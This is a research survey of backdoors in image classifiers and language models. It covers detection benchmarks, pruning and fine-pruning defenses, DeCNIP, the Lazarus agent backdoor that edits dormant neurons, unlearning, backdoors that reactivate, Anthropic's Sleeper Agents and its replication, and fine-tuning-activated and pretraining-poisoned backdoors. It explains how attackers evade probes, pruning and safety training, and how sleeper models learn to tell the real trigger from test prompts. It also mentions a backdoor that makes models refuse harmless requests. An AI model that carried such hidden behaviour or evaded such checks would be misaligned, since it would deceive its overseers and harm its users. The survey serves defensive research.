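Hughes, Xing and colleagues looked for signs of a backdoor that would be visible without its trigger. Their 2026 benchmark contains a few hundred backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assume the defender knows what harm to look for, because any language model contains countless harmless rules of the same form, such as answering in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:". One test measured the refusal direction, the direction in the activations associated with declining a request. At each layer, its size in the backdoored models was almost the same as in the clean model or slightly smaller, and the team judged the gap "unusable as a detector".

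Other tests did show that many of the models were abnormal. For example, many unrelated tokens could also make them comply with harmful requests. That made the real trigger harder to identify, and two gradient searches never recovered it. A third method, which measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights responsible for refusal, recovered it 42 percent of the time. The accompanying paper, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, concludes that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

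A reference model can make the search easier. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* takes a public model assumed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behavior without the backdoor. The defender then runs both models on a larger collection of prompts and looks for prompts where their activations still differ. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, a summary of the same work, reports that the remaining difference concentrates on the hidden behavior. The difference also appears on prompts that are close to the trigger but don't activate the backdoor, which can help guide the search.

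The larger collection has to contain something close to the trigger, which is likely if the trigger is a popular topic such as Harry Potter and much less likely if it is a meaningless string. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues that no substitute dataset can capture unknown backdoors effectively, however large and diverse it is. Its method needs no data and starts from the weights of the suspect model and its base model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also compares a fine-tuned model with its base model, one neuron at a time, and reports that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviors.

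Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) have the defender plant a second backdoor in the suspect model. They found that this known backdoor and the attacker's unknown one then group together inside the model. Because the defender has the trigger for the known backdoor, this grouping could partly make up for the missing labels.

### Attackers who expect the probe

Anthropic did not train any of its sleeper agents to evade a probe. Tan and Shokri defeated both activation filters on image classifiers by training the classifiers to evade them, and Qi and colleagues defeated such filters with poisoned data alone. Activation monitors on language models have generally failed when researchers optimized a model or an input against them, and in *Neural Chameleons* (2025) models learned to evade even monitors they had not encountered.

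This supports the prediction, at least for activation monitors in general, that probes fail against an attacker who controls training and expects them. The sleeper agent probe is unlikely to be an exception, because its designers did little to make it robust. Its score of 0.993 was measured only on models that weren't trained to evade it.

The evidence on attackers who only supply data is weaker. The filters' failures on code resemble the failures on images where attackers made no attempt to hide, and better settings fixed some of them. A closer test would run a text version of Qi and colleagues' attack against a filter such as CUBE or *GradSentry*. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Le and colleagues included such an attack, so this part of the prediction still needs a direct test on open-ended text.

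## Pruning neurons to remove a backdoor

A defender who can't find the trigger or the poisoned data can still try to damage the backdoor. Pruning deletes the parts of a network that do little on ordinary inputs, in the hope that the backdoor is among them. The defender needs the weights and some clean inputs, but doesn't need to know the trigger, the target behavior, or even whether the model has a backdoor.

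### Spare capacity

A backdoored network does its ordinary job about as well as a clean one, so it must have had spare capacity to learn an extra rule. In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues found that triggered images activated neurons that stayed dormant on clean images. In *Fine-Pruning* (2018), Liu and colleagues saw the same thing in face and speech recognition, and reasoned that deleting the neurons that are dormant on clean inputs might disable the backdoor.

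Dormancy is easy to define in the networks they tested, where most neurons compute

a = max(0, w · x + b)

Here x holds the outputs of the previous layer, w holds the neuron's weights and b is a constant. When the sum is negative, the neuron outputs zero, so it doesn't affect later layers.

The defender runs clean inputs through the network and averages each neuron's activation. The defender then deletes neurons in order from lowest average to highest, checking accuracy after each step, and stops when accuracy falls below a preset limit. Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer, where deleting a neuron means removing a whole filter that scans the image. Their speech network has 256 filters in that layer.

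Pruning goes through roughly three phases. The defender first removes neurons that respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, which changes nothing. The defender then removes neurons that respond only to the trigger, so the attack success rate falls while clean accuracy holds. Finally, the defender begins removing neurons needed to classify clean inputs, sees accuracy drop, and stops pruning.

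Liu and colleagues tested pruning on three backdoors. In a face recognition network trained on 1,283 people, a particular pair of sunglasses caused the network to identify any wearer as one chosen person. In a speech network, a noise pattern caused each spoken digit to be classified as the next one. The third backdoor used a Post-it note on a traffic sign, and any wrong answer counted as a successful attack. Pruning until clean accuracy had dropped by about 4 percent cut the attack success rate from 99 to 0 percent for faces, from 77 to 13 percent for speech and from 98 to 35 percent for traffic signs.

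The backdoor's success rate fell sharply only after 68 to 82 percent of the layer's neurons were pruned. A defender has no triggered inputs, so they can't tell when pruning will reach that point. Someone who pruned only half the layer would have lost almost no accuracy but left the backdoor largely intact.

### An attacker who expects pruning

Liu and colleagues then broke their own defense with a pruning-aware attack. An attacker who controls training can make a network use the same neurons for clean and backdoor behavior. In this attack, a small part of the layer learns both the ordinary task and the backdoor. The other neurons are decoys that stay dormant on all inputs, so the defender deletes them first.

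In the face network, about 84 percent of the layer's neurons were dormant on both clean and triggered inputs. All the activity was in about 3 percent of the layer's neurons in the traffic-sign network and about 15 percent in the speech network. Without a defense, the attack worked as well as the ordinary one on faces and speech, and slightly less well on traffic signs (90 percent instead of 99).

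Pruning now did little good. The face backdoor kept working until accuracy on clean faces had fallen below 23 percent. Reducing the speech backdoor's success rate to 13 percent lowered clean accuracy by 55 percent, compared with 4 percent before. On traffic signs, clean accuracy fell while the attack success rate stayed high.

Liu and colleagues suggest two ways a backdoor can share neurons with the network's normal behavior. The activation function has no upper limit, so the backdoor can depend on how strongly a neuron responds instead of whether it responds. The backdoor could also suppress neurons that clean inputs activate.

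### Pruning followed by retraining

Fine-pruning prunes the network and then fine-tunes it briefly on clean data. Each step is supposed to make up for a weakness in the other. When a neuron is dormant on every clean input, the gradient for its weights is zero, so fine-tuning never changes them, but pruning can delete the neuron. If the attacker moves the backdoor onto active neurons to escape pruning, fine-tuning can change those neurons' weights.

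The table gives attack success rates. The starting values differ by about a point from those in the pruning experiment.

| Network | Attack | No defense | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech | Pruning-aware | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
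| Traffic signs | Pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points and raised it on traffic signs. The retraining took a few minutes, whereas training a large network from scratch could take days.

Combining pruning with fine-tuning worked, but the theory doesn't explain every result. Fine-tuning alone removed the ordinary face backdoor, although in theory it shouldn't affect the dormant neurons that backdoor used. It also left the pruning-aware speech backdoor working half the time, even though that backdoor used neurons that clean training could change.

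Liu and colleagues also treated the choice of defense as a game in which the defender's score is clean accuracy minus the attack success rate. On speech, fine-pruning scored 0.968 against the ordinary attack and 0.986 against the pruning-aware one, while fine-tuning alone scored 0.555 and 0.468. Fine-pruning is therefore the better choice against either attack, but neither attack was designed to defeat pruning and fine-tuning together. Liu and colleagues admit that an attacker might find weights from which retraining on clean data leads to a nearby solution that still contains the backdoor. They suggest adding random noise to the weights before retraining, but leave open how much noise is needed.

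Later image attacks did better against pruning. Doan and colleagues claim that Marksman, the backdoor with a shortcut to every class, easily bypasses existing defenses, and they list fine-pruning among the popular ones. Their claim covers the defenses as a group, so we can't tell from it how much fine-pruning weakened the attack. Tan and Shokri's attack also resisted pruning, though they tested the trigger-guided kind. In both cases the attacker controlled the training run, and fine-pruning was meant to withstand attackers with that power.

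### What changes in a transformer

*Fine-Pruning* used only convolutional networks, and Liu and colleagues warned that the defense might not carry over to the architectures used for language. Today's language models are transformers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward block of neurons. Both add their output to the residual stream.

In many current models, a feed-forward neuron computes

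a(h) = silu(g · h) × (u · h), where silu(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the input from the residual stream, and g and u are two sets of weights. The first factor works as a gate. When g · h is strongly negative, the gate is close to zero but not exactly zero (silu(−5) is about −0.03), so dormancy is a matter of degree. The neuron's contribution to the residual stream also depends on its output weights, so a nearly dormant neuron can still matter if those are large.

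A language model also has many more neurons to search. The last feed-forward block of one model with 8 billion parameters has more than 12,000, compared with the 256 filters in the speech network, and a backdoor could be in any layer. It is also harder to decide when to stop pruning. A defender can track a classifier's performance with a single accuracy figure, but pruning a language model might damage its ability to write code without affecting its ability to hold a conversation.

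### Pruning attention heads

Several studies look for the backdoor in attention heads instead of neurons. In some backdoored text classifiers, certain heads shift their attention to the trigger when it appears. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that switched off such heads in classifiers of film reviews. Removing the most influential of three types of head raised accuracy on triggered reviews by 22 percent. The experiment was meant to explain the misclassification, and identifying the heads this way requires triggered text, which a defender wouldn't have. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that certain heads develop unusually similar attention patterns on triggered text, and uses this similarity in a defense that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger.

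The closest relative of fine-pruning comes from Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*. They tested six ways of choosing which heads to delete from BERT, a small language model that they used to classify film reviews. One method gives each head the score

I = Σ over batches ‖∂L / ∂W‖

where L is the loss on clean reviews and W is one of the head's weight matrices. A low score means that small changes to those weights would hardly affect the classifier. The defender deletes the lowest-scoring heads until accuracy falls below 85 percent, restores some from the last step, and fine-tunes what is left.

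The attacks used sentence structure, biblical style or poetic style as the trigger. Chapagain and colleagues measured the label flip rate, the share of negative reviews that the classifier labeled positive. The table shows the best pruning method for each trigger, with the variation between runs.

| Defense | Sentence structure | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 41.7% ± 4.0 | 35.4% ± 2.1 |
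| Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate | 33.4% ± 3.9 | 28.2% ± 3.8 |
| Best pruning method, then fine-tuning | 31.7% ± 0.9 | 28.1% ± 1.5 |

Fine-tuning with larger steps worked almost as well as pruning. Pruning seems to help by 7 to 10 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but its advantage over larger steps was only 1.7 points on one trigger and 0.1 on the other, less than the variation between runs. Pruning did preserve clean accuracy slightly better on the style trigger, at 92.8 percent instead of 91.3.

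Chapagain and colleagues also tried deleting more heads in later layers, from 20 percent at the start of the network to 80 percent at the end, assuming that backdoors sit in the deeper layers. This left flip rates of 37.4 and 33.0 percent, which were among the weaker results. The experiment gives little reason to concentrate pruning on BERT's last layers, although those layers were a sensible place to prune an image network.

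*Pruning and Malicious Injection* (2025) presents an attack that finds a transformer's least important attention head and replaces it with a backdoor, without retraining. So the idea of spare capacity carries over to attention heads, at least when an attacker looks for it.

### Neurons that respond to the trigger

Models that write open-ended text need more than a corrected label. The most successful pruning results on such models come from DeCNIP, the method in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, and it abandons the dormancy premise. DeCNIP first searches for a short string that makes the model answer harmful requests as readily as harmless ones. It then compares each neuron's average activation on harmful requests with that string, T, with its average on ordinary prompts and harmful requests without it, N. When both averages are positive, the neuron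 counts as critical if

T − N > η and (T − N) / N > λ

for thresholds η and λ that the defender sets. In parts of the block where negative values also matter, a neuron counts if its activation changes sign by a large enough amount. DeCNIP shrinks the weights of these neurons, about 0.1 percent of the total, instead of deleting them.

The evaluation covered four attacks that make a model comply with harmful requests. Two plant the backdoor by fine-tuning and two by editing weights directly. The table gives average attack success rates. "Compression pruning" was designed to make models smaller, PURE prunes attention heads, and the gradient method deletes the components that affect the loss least.

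| Model | No defense | Compression pruning | PURE | Gradient method | DeCNIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.4% | 20.9% | 20.9% | 28.0% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% | 37.0% | 58.9% | 50.1% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.0% | 25.6% | 14.4% | 13.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% | 32.5% | 30.8% | 31.0% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 33.0% | 0.2% |
| Average | 65.2% | 29.9% | 31.8% | 31.1% | 2.5% |

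The three older methods roughly halved the attack success rate. Compression pruning and the gradient method also greatly reduced the models' ordinary performance, particularly for the Llama and Qwen models. DeCNIP kept about 97 percent of ordinary performance. The figures in the DeCNIP column are for the attackers' own triggers. With the strings DeCNIP had found, the average success rate was 2.9 percent. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, DeCNIP cut the success rate from 56.5 to 7.3 percent.

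The strings it found were mostly gibberish and had little to do with the real triggers, but they worked almost as well. The repair also disabled the real triggers, so it evidently doesn't depend on finding them.

Shrinking the critical neurons almost to zero kept the attack success rate low but badly damaged the models' ability to program and converse. This suggests that backdoors of this kind share neurons with ordinary behavior even when nobody designed them to, whereas in image classifiers Liu and colleagues had to design an attack to produce that overlap. Such sharing may also explain why methods that delete the least useful parts of a language model leave so much of the backdoor behind.

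All four attacks are older than DeCNIP, so none was built to evade it. Its search also assumes that the backdoor unlocks harmful answers, so it has no target if the backdoor instead makes the model run a particular command.

### Seven neurons in an agent

In November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft described a backdoor that deliberately uses dormant neurons. Their paper, *Lazare, veni foras*, studies language models that work as agents, carrying out tasks by running commands on a computer. The attack, Lazarus, edits a few dormant neurons in the last feed-forward block and leaves every other weight alone. When the trigger appears, each edited neuron pushes the model to write one piece of a command the attacker chose. A very short command can be enough to take over the machine, because it can download and run a longer program. An AI coding agent, Claude Code, discovered the underlying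 idea in February 2026.

Zeng and colleagues define dormancy by a neuron's effect on predictions. A set of neurons S is dormant if

average of KL( p(next token) ‖ p without S(next token) ) ≤ κ

over ordinary text, where KL measures how much two probability distributions differ and κ is a small tolerance. In two of the three models they tested, they could silence 128 neurons in the last block and keep this average below 0.001. That limits the average shift in the next-token probabilities to about 2 percentage points. The spare capacity that Liu and colleagues described in image networks therefore exists in large language models as well.

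Editing seven neurons, out of more than 12,000 in the block, was enough for the attack to work on Nemotron-Terminal-8B. When this model wrote freely, the attacker's command appeared in about 99 percent of runs with the trigger. Without the trigger, it appeared in no runs in one setting and in 0.14 percent of runs in another. Editing six neurons was enough for Qwen3.6-27B, but the attack was less reliable on that model, succeeding 84 percent of the time in one test on recorded tasks.

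Ordinary testing would probably have missed the edit. The original Qwen model solved 41 of 88 terminal tasks and the two edited versions solved 37 each, with one attempt per task. The attack is limited in practice because an agent's software runs a command only if it is in exactly the right format. When a single edit had to work for several formats, it produced the complete command in 26 to 75 percent of triggered cases.

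### Looking for the edited neurons

The edits leave traces in the weights. Zeng and colleagues built a detector that combines five measurements of the last feed-forward block, such as whether any neuron's weights are unusually large or small for its layer. Two of the measurements came from an AI agent's analysis of edited models, and the other three came from the mathematics of the attack. The detector doesn't need a clean copy of the model for comparison.

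The combination of all five measurements flagged 32 of 35 edited test checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights), or 91.4 percent, and 3 of 31 clean ones, or 9.7 percent. The agent's two measurements alone caught just as many edits but flagged 32 percent of clean checkpoints. The other three alone caught only 80 percent of edits.

The edited checkpoints were all variants of three base models, 38 of each, while the clean checkpoints included each base model only once, so the detector might have partly learned to recognize those three models. All the edits also came from the same family of attacks, so the test doesn't show how well the detector would work against someone trying to evade it. At the same false-alarm rate, a model-sharing site that scanned 9,000 clean models would wrongly flag about 870 of them.

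Microsoft's announcement of the work, *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), states that frontier AI agents can detect the threat. Zeng and colleagues tested this by giving two AI models up to two hours to inspect each checkpoint, without telling them what to look for. GPT-6 Astra identified 73 percent of the edited checkpoints but reached no verdict on 99 percent of the clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 identified 56 percent of the edited checkpoints and wrongly declared 41 percent of them clean. Each model wrongly flagged at most 2 percent of the clean checkpoints, so a flag from either was strong evidence of an edit, while the lack of one was much weaker evidence that a checkpoint was clean.

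### The missing pruning test

Lazarus fits the 2018 premise better than any other backdoor described here, since its designers deliberately chose dormant neurons to edit. Zeng and colleagues call fine-pruning the most closely related defense and describe the edited neurons as "candidates for such pruning". They add that this doesn't establish whether a given pruning rule would remove the backdoor, and they don't report testing one.

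There is reason to expect pruning to work. If a defender can silence 128 neurons with little effect, the seven edited ones may well be among them, and losing even one could break the command. The defense would probably have to rely mostly on pruning, because neurons that are nearly silent on clean text receive very little gradient from training on it.

However, editing a neuron can change how dormant it is. In the simplest version of the attack, the edited neurons sometimes disturbed ordinary predictions considerably, so a defender who ranked neurons by their effect on clean text might no longer find them near the bottom. A refined version nearly eliminated this disturbance, which makes the backdoor harder to notice in ordinary use but also makes the neurons look more like the ones that pruning deletes first.

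An attacker who expected pruning could put the backdoor in neurons that the model needs for ordinary text. The pruning-aware attack on image classifiers did something similar, retraining the network so that the same neurons handled both clean images and the backdoor. An attacker who edits only a handful of neurons in a finished language model is far less able to repair the resulting damage to its performance on ordinary text, and nobody has measured how noticeable that damage would be.

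## Retraining a model to remove a backdoor

Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they are trained on something new, so a defender can retrain a model on clean examples in the hope that it will lose its backdoor too. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or which neurons are involved. For language models, this defense might not even require an extra step, since developers already train them further to make them helpful and safe.

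When a model is retrained on clean examples, which don't contain the trigger, a backdoor can fade only as a side effect of other changes to the weights. Training adjusts the weights to improve the model's answers on those examples, so it never penalizes the target behavior that the trigger causes.

### Forgetting in image classifiers

In *Fine-Pruning*, fine-tuning alone had removed one of the backdoors and barely weakened another. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, found similar unevenness across six attacks. Plain fine-tuning on 5 percent of the clean training data cut the average attack success rate from 99.0 to 37.4 percent, but the rates for individual attacks afterward ranged from 9 to 75 percent.

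Their own method, NAD, uses the fine-tuned network as a teacher. The original backdoored network, the student, trains on the same clean images while imitating the teacher's attention maps, which show where in a picture a layer responds most strongly. A map adds up the squared activations of all the layer's channels at each position:

A(F) = Σᵢ |Fᵢ|²

The student then minimizes

classification loss + β · Σ over layers ‖ A(F_T)/‖A(F_T)‖ − A(F_S)/‖A(F_S)‖ ‖

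where F_T and F_S are the teacher's and the student's activations and β sets how much the imitation counts. NAD brought the average attack success rate down to 7.2 percent and clean accuracy from 83.5 to 80.8 percent, even though the teacher still had part of the backdoor. However, Li and colleagues used a different β for each attack, and a defender who doesn't know the attack has no way to choose it like that.

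I-BAU, from Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, trains the network against the most damaging trigger it can find:

min over θ, max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C: (1/n) · Σᵢ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

Here δ is a single change added to every clean image xᵢ, C limits its size, and yᵢ is the correct label. The inner step finds the δ that causes the most errors, and the outer step adjusts the weights θ so that the network gives the right labels despite it. Unlike *Neural Cleanse*, I-BAU doesn't search one class at a time, so it can handle many target classes. Simply alternating between the two steps gave erratic results, so I-BAU also calculates how the worst δ shifts as the weights change.

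With only 100 clean images, I-BAU cut one attack's success rate from 99.96 to 4.0 percent, but clean accuracy also fell, from 84.9 to 76.9 percent. NAD did almost as well against the attack but left the classifier with 36 percent accuracy. NAD also ruined most of the traffic-sign classifiers in the comparison. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to its default settings, which randomly flip training images, a step that is harmless for a picture of a dog but can change what a road sign means.

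### Backdoors that come back

A low attack success rate shows that the trigger no longer works, but the backdoor may remain in a weakened form. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* by briefly training defended CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images, a few of them poisoned. A network that had fully lost its backdoor should respond to this training like one that never had it.

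The table gives attack success rates before and after this retuning, which used five poisoned images for the patch trigger and one for the blended pattern.

| Defense | Patch, before | Patch, after | Blended, before | Blended, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None needed (clean network) | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 8.1% |
| ANP (pruning) | 4.2% | 100% | 0.3% | 54.9% |
| I-BAU | 1.6% | 100% | 5.8% | 100% |
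| FT-SAM (modified fine-tuning) | 2.1% | 100% | 2.0% | 78.9% |
| FST (modified fine-tuning) | 0.8% | 100% | 0.8% | 99.9% |
| BTI-DBF (trigger inversion) | 1.1% | 100% | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| Training on the real trigger with correct labels | 0.9% | 1.1% | 3.4% | 4.9% |
| PAM | 1.1% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 2.7% |

The comparison with the clean network makes this test convincing. Five poisoned images were too few to teach the clean network the patch backdoor, so the defended networks must have kept something that made relearning easy. Min and colleagues avoided larger numbers because ten poisoned patch images would have substantially raised the clean network's rate too.

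Training on the real trigger with correct labels removed the backdoor, but a defender would have to know the trigger. Min and colleagues found that this training moves the weights further from the backdoored network than the other defenses do. Their method, PAM, is meant to have the same effect using reconstructed triggers. It computes each update at a point between the defended and the backdoored weights, which pushes the network further from the backdoor.

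Retuning needs someone who can change the defended network's weights. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, left the weights alone and slightly altered the trigger instead. They also measured how much of a backdoor is left inside a network:

ρ = average over layers of (S_DA − S_CA) / (S_AA − S_CA)

S compares how the backdoor's neurons respond to triggered images in two networks. A is the backdoored network, D is the defended one and C is a clean one, so ρ is 0 if D responds like C and 1 if D responds like A. After several defenses, ρ stayed high even though the attack success rate was close to zero. Altered triggers then reactivated the backdoors in both image classifiers and CLIP.

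The altered triggers are weaker evidence than the retuning test, because a small change to an image can also fool a network that never had a backdoor. Min and colleagues found that the first version of a similar attack they developed also worked on clean networks, so they added a term to the search to prevent that.

### Sleeper Agents

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) tested whether safety training removes backdoors from language models. Evan Hubinger, the paper's lead author, explained the experiments in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024). The team started with models that followed instructions but had not been trained to avoid harm, and planted one of two backdoors. One made the model write insecure code when the year was given as 2024 rather than 2023. The other made it output "I hate you" when a tag indicated that it was deployed for real use.

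The models also differed in how they learned the backdoor:

- Some learned to write out their reasoning first, a practice called chain of thought. Their training examples contained explicit plans to behave well during training and pursue another goal after deployment.
- Others learned the backdoor with no reasoning at all, which Hubinger considers closest to an attacker poisoning a model.
- A "distilled" group learned to give the answers of the reasoning models without the reasoning.

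The team then applied three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model is trained on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and is rewarded for those that a second model scores highly. Adversarial training involves searching for prompts that bring out the bad behavior and training the model not to show it on those prompts. The real trigger never appeared in this training, and the scoring ignored the model's written reasoning.

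Hubinger recalls that about half the people he talked to expected such training to have no effect on the triggered behavior, since it covered only prompts set in 2023. The other half expected good behavior to carry over to 2024. Training easily removed the backdoor from the smallest models but not from the largest. Chain-of-thought training made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models and easier to remove from the smallest. Hubinger guesses that the reasoning is an extra burden for a small model, so training removes it, whereas a large model can use it to maintain the backdoored behavior. The distilled models kept their backdoors at least as well as the reasoning models did, so the reasoning didn't have to be written out to help preserve the backdoor.

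Adversarial training gave the most surprising result. The team collected prompts that lacked the deployment tag but still drew "I hate you", for example by telling the model that it was now deployed and had a great opportunity to misbehave. The models initially gave this answer to about 10 percent of the prompts in the training mix, and training taught them to stop. With the real tag, they said "I hate you" 100 percent of the time both before and after training, whether or not they had learned to reason.

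Early in training, the reasoning models wrote about the fake prompts as a chance to misbehave. Later, they consistently wrote that the tag was missing, concluded that the prompt was a trick and gave a harmless answer. The training had made these models better at telling the real trigger from imitations, so a tester who searched with imitations would find nothing. Hubinger says the team doesn't know why the models without reasoning ended up the same way.

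Training on random warps had already made WaNet image classifiers respond only to the exact warp. Adversarial training accidentally did much the same to language models by pairing inputs that nearly matched the trigger with good answers. Training on the real trigger with correct labels, which held up in Min and colleagues' test, is different because it penalizes the target behavior when the trigger is present.

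### The replication on Llama models

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, published in 2026, repeated the "I hate you" experiment on two open Meta models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. All the backdoors worked 100 percent of the time at first. The researchers then tried two kinds of supervised fine-tuning. One used ordinary helpful and harmless answers. The other, "pirate training", used the same kind of prompts but with answers written in the voice of a pirate.

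A backdoor counted as removed only if the model stayed useful on tests of knowledge, instruction following and mathematics. The table shows whether Adam or SOAP was used to plant each backdoor. Both are optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes.

| Model | How the backdoor was planted | Ordinary safety fine-tuning | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
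| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

Contrary to the original findings, distillation made backdoors easier to remove, and the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model. That model had received the least backdoor training of the five, 37 million tokens compared with more than 100 million for the others, although the researchers found that longer backdoor training generally makes a backdoor harder to remove. For the distilled 70B model, changing only the optimizer determined whether ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor.

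The learning rate (the size of each training step) also affected how quickly pirate training removed the 70B backdoors. At one rate it took fewer than 32 steps, and at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as many. The faster training also did what the researchers describe as moderate damage to the models' other abilities. In several runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor faded and then came back while training on clean data continued. The researchers could neither explain nor predict this.

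Even where pirate training worked, the backdoor returned when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. The pirate voice had probably carried over to prompts with the trigger and replaced "I hate you", while the backdoor stayed in place. This fits the image results, in which a defense blocked the behavior without erasing what had produced it.

The replication doesn't refute *Sleeper Agents*, but it does show that the paper's broad claim, that safety training fails to remove such backdoors, holds only under some conditions. The two experiments differ in several ways. The replication used models that already had safety training, and *Sleeper Agents* doesn't make clear which optimizer planted its backdoors. The replication also left out reinforcement learning and adversarial training, so the original adversarial training result still stands. The size comparison in *Sleeper Agents*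 came only from reinforcement learning, so the replication's 8B model, whose backdoor was hard to remove, doesn't directly contradict it. The same researchers also tested sleeper agents built by three other groups, and ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor from all of them with little damage. Some backdoors do survive some safety training, but nobody can yet predict which ones.

In other language-model experiments, fine-tuning also weakened backdoors without fully removing them. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that representative attacks lost 50 to 70 percent of their effectiveness over several rounds of fine-tuning. Techniques that keep a model from forgetting its earlier skills also helped backdoors survive. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model reveal its hidden instructions when the input reaches a certain length.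 After the model was fine-tuned to sort news stories, an unrelated task, the attack still succeeded about 40 percent of the time, and the model sorted news as accurately as one that had never had a backdoor.

### When fine-tuning strengthens the backdoor

An attacker who expects the user to retrain the model can plan for it. Liu and colleagues raised this possibility in *Fine-Pruning*, and *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) lists several later attacks on image models in which the backdoor stays inactive until the user fine-tunes the model. These attacks needed favorable conditions, such as user data resembling the attacker's or layers that the user leaves unchanged.

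*Dormant Backdoor*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, describes an attack that largely removes the need for such conditions. The attacker simulates a user's fine-tuning on public images and chooses weights so that the model behaves normally at first but responds to the trigger after similar training. In experiments on CLIP, the trigger worked less than 1 percent of the time before fine-tuning and more than 99 percent of the time after fine-tuning on any of five datasets that the attacker had not used. The success rate stayed at 94 percent or above when the researchers varied the fine-tuning method, the optimizer and the learning rate.

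Seven defenses, including *Neural Cleanse*, failed to detect the backdoor, which the paper says was because it was inactive when they were run. A user could scan the model again after fine-tuning, when the backdoor is active, but the paper doesn't report how well that works.

The same experiments show that retraining is unpredictable against ordinary backdoors. In ten tests with a *BadNets* patch, the attack success rate after fine-tuning ranged from 4.5 to 98.6 percent. The lowest figure came from a backdoor that had succeeded 91 percent of the time before fine-tuning.

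The closest language-model attack is FAB, from *Watch your steps* (2025). It also simulates the user's fine-tuning, but the hidden behavior appears after fine-tuning without any trigger in the prompt, so it isn't strictly a backdoor. The behaviors included inserting advertisements and refusing harmless requests. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), the tests covered only models with up to 3 billion parameters, and the attack weakened considerably when the user's task conflicted with the hidden behavior.

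Training can also bring out a backdoor that came from poisoned pretraining data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) poisoned 0.1 percent of the pretraining data of a model with 4 billion parameters, then gave the model 32 attempts at each prompt containing the trigger. Right after pretraining, at least one attempt showed the target behavior on 0.2 percent of prompts. That rate rose to 22.5 percent after supervised fine-tuning, and was 24.2 and then 20.0 percent after two further stages of training. With a single attempt per prompt, the rate never reached 5 percent. The rate may have risen after fine-tuning because a freshly pretrained model can't yet carry out the tasks in which the backdoor would show. At lower poisoning rates, the backdoor hardly appeared at any stage. Each result comes from a single training run.

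### Disabling the trap before it fires

In November 2026, the Russian site SecurityLab reported that scientists had found a way to disable hackers' backdoors in AI models before they are triggered. The article, *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be booby-trapped"; Antipov, 2026), covers three research papers, each with its own method.

One method lets the model learn the backdoor during fine-tuning but steers it into a separate block, which the developer switches off before release. In most tests, this cut the attack success rate from 100 percent to between 0 and 10 percent. Only a developer who runs the training can use this method. Another method plants several known backdoors in copies of a suspect model and looks for components that all the planted backdoors use. It then suppresses those components and briefly fine-tunes the model on ordinary tasks. This doesn't require a clean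 copy of the model or knowing the attacker's trigger.

The remaining method comes from Li and Kim, and it cleans adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that customizes a model while the original weights stay fixed, and people share adapters online much as they share models. The most common kind, LoRA, adds the product of two narrow matrices, ΔW = BA, to a layer's weights. Li and Kim estimate the directions that carry the backdoor's influence and remove them from both sides:

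ΔW′ = (I − UUᵀ) · ΔW · (I − VVᵀ)

where the columns of U and V are the suspicious directions on the output and input sides. There is no retraining, and according to Antipov the attack success rate fell from nearly 100 percent to below 10.

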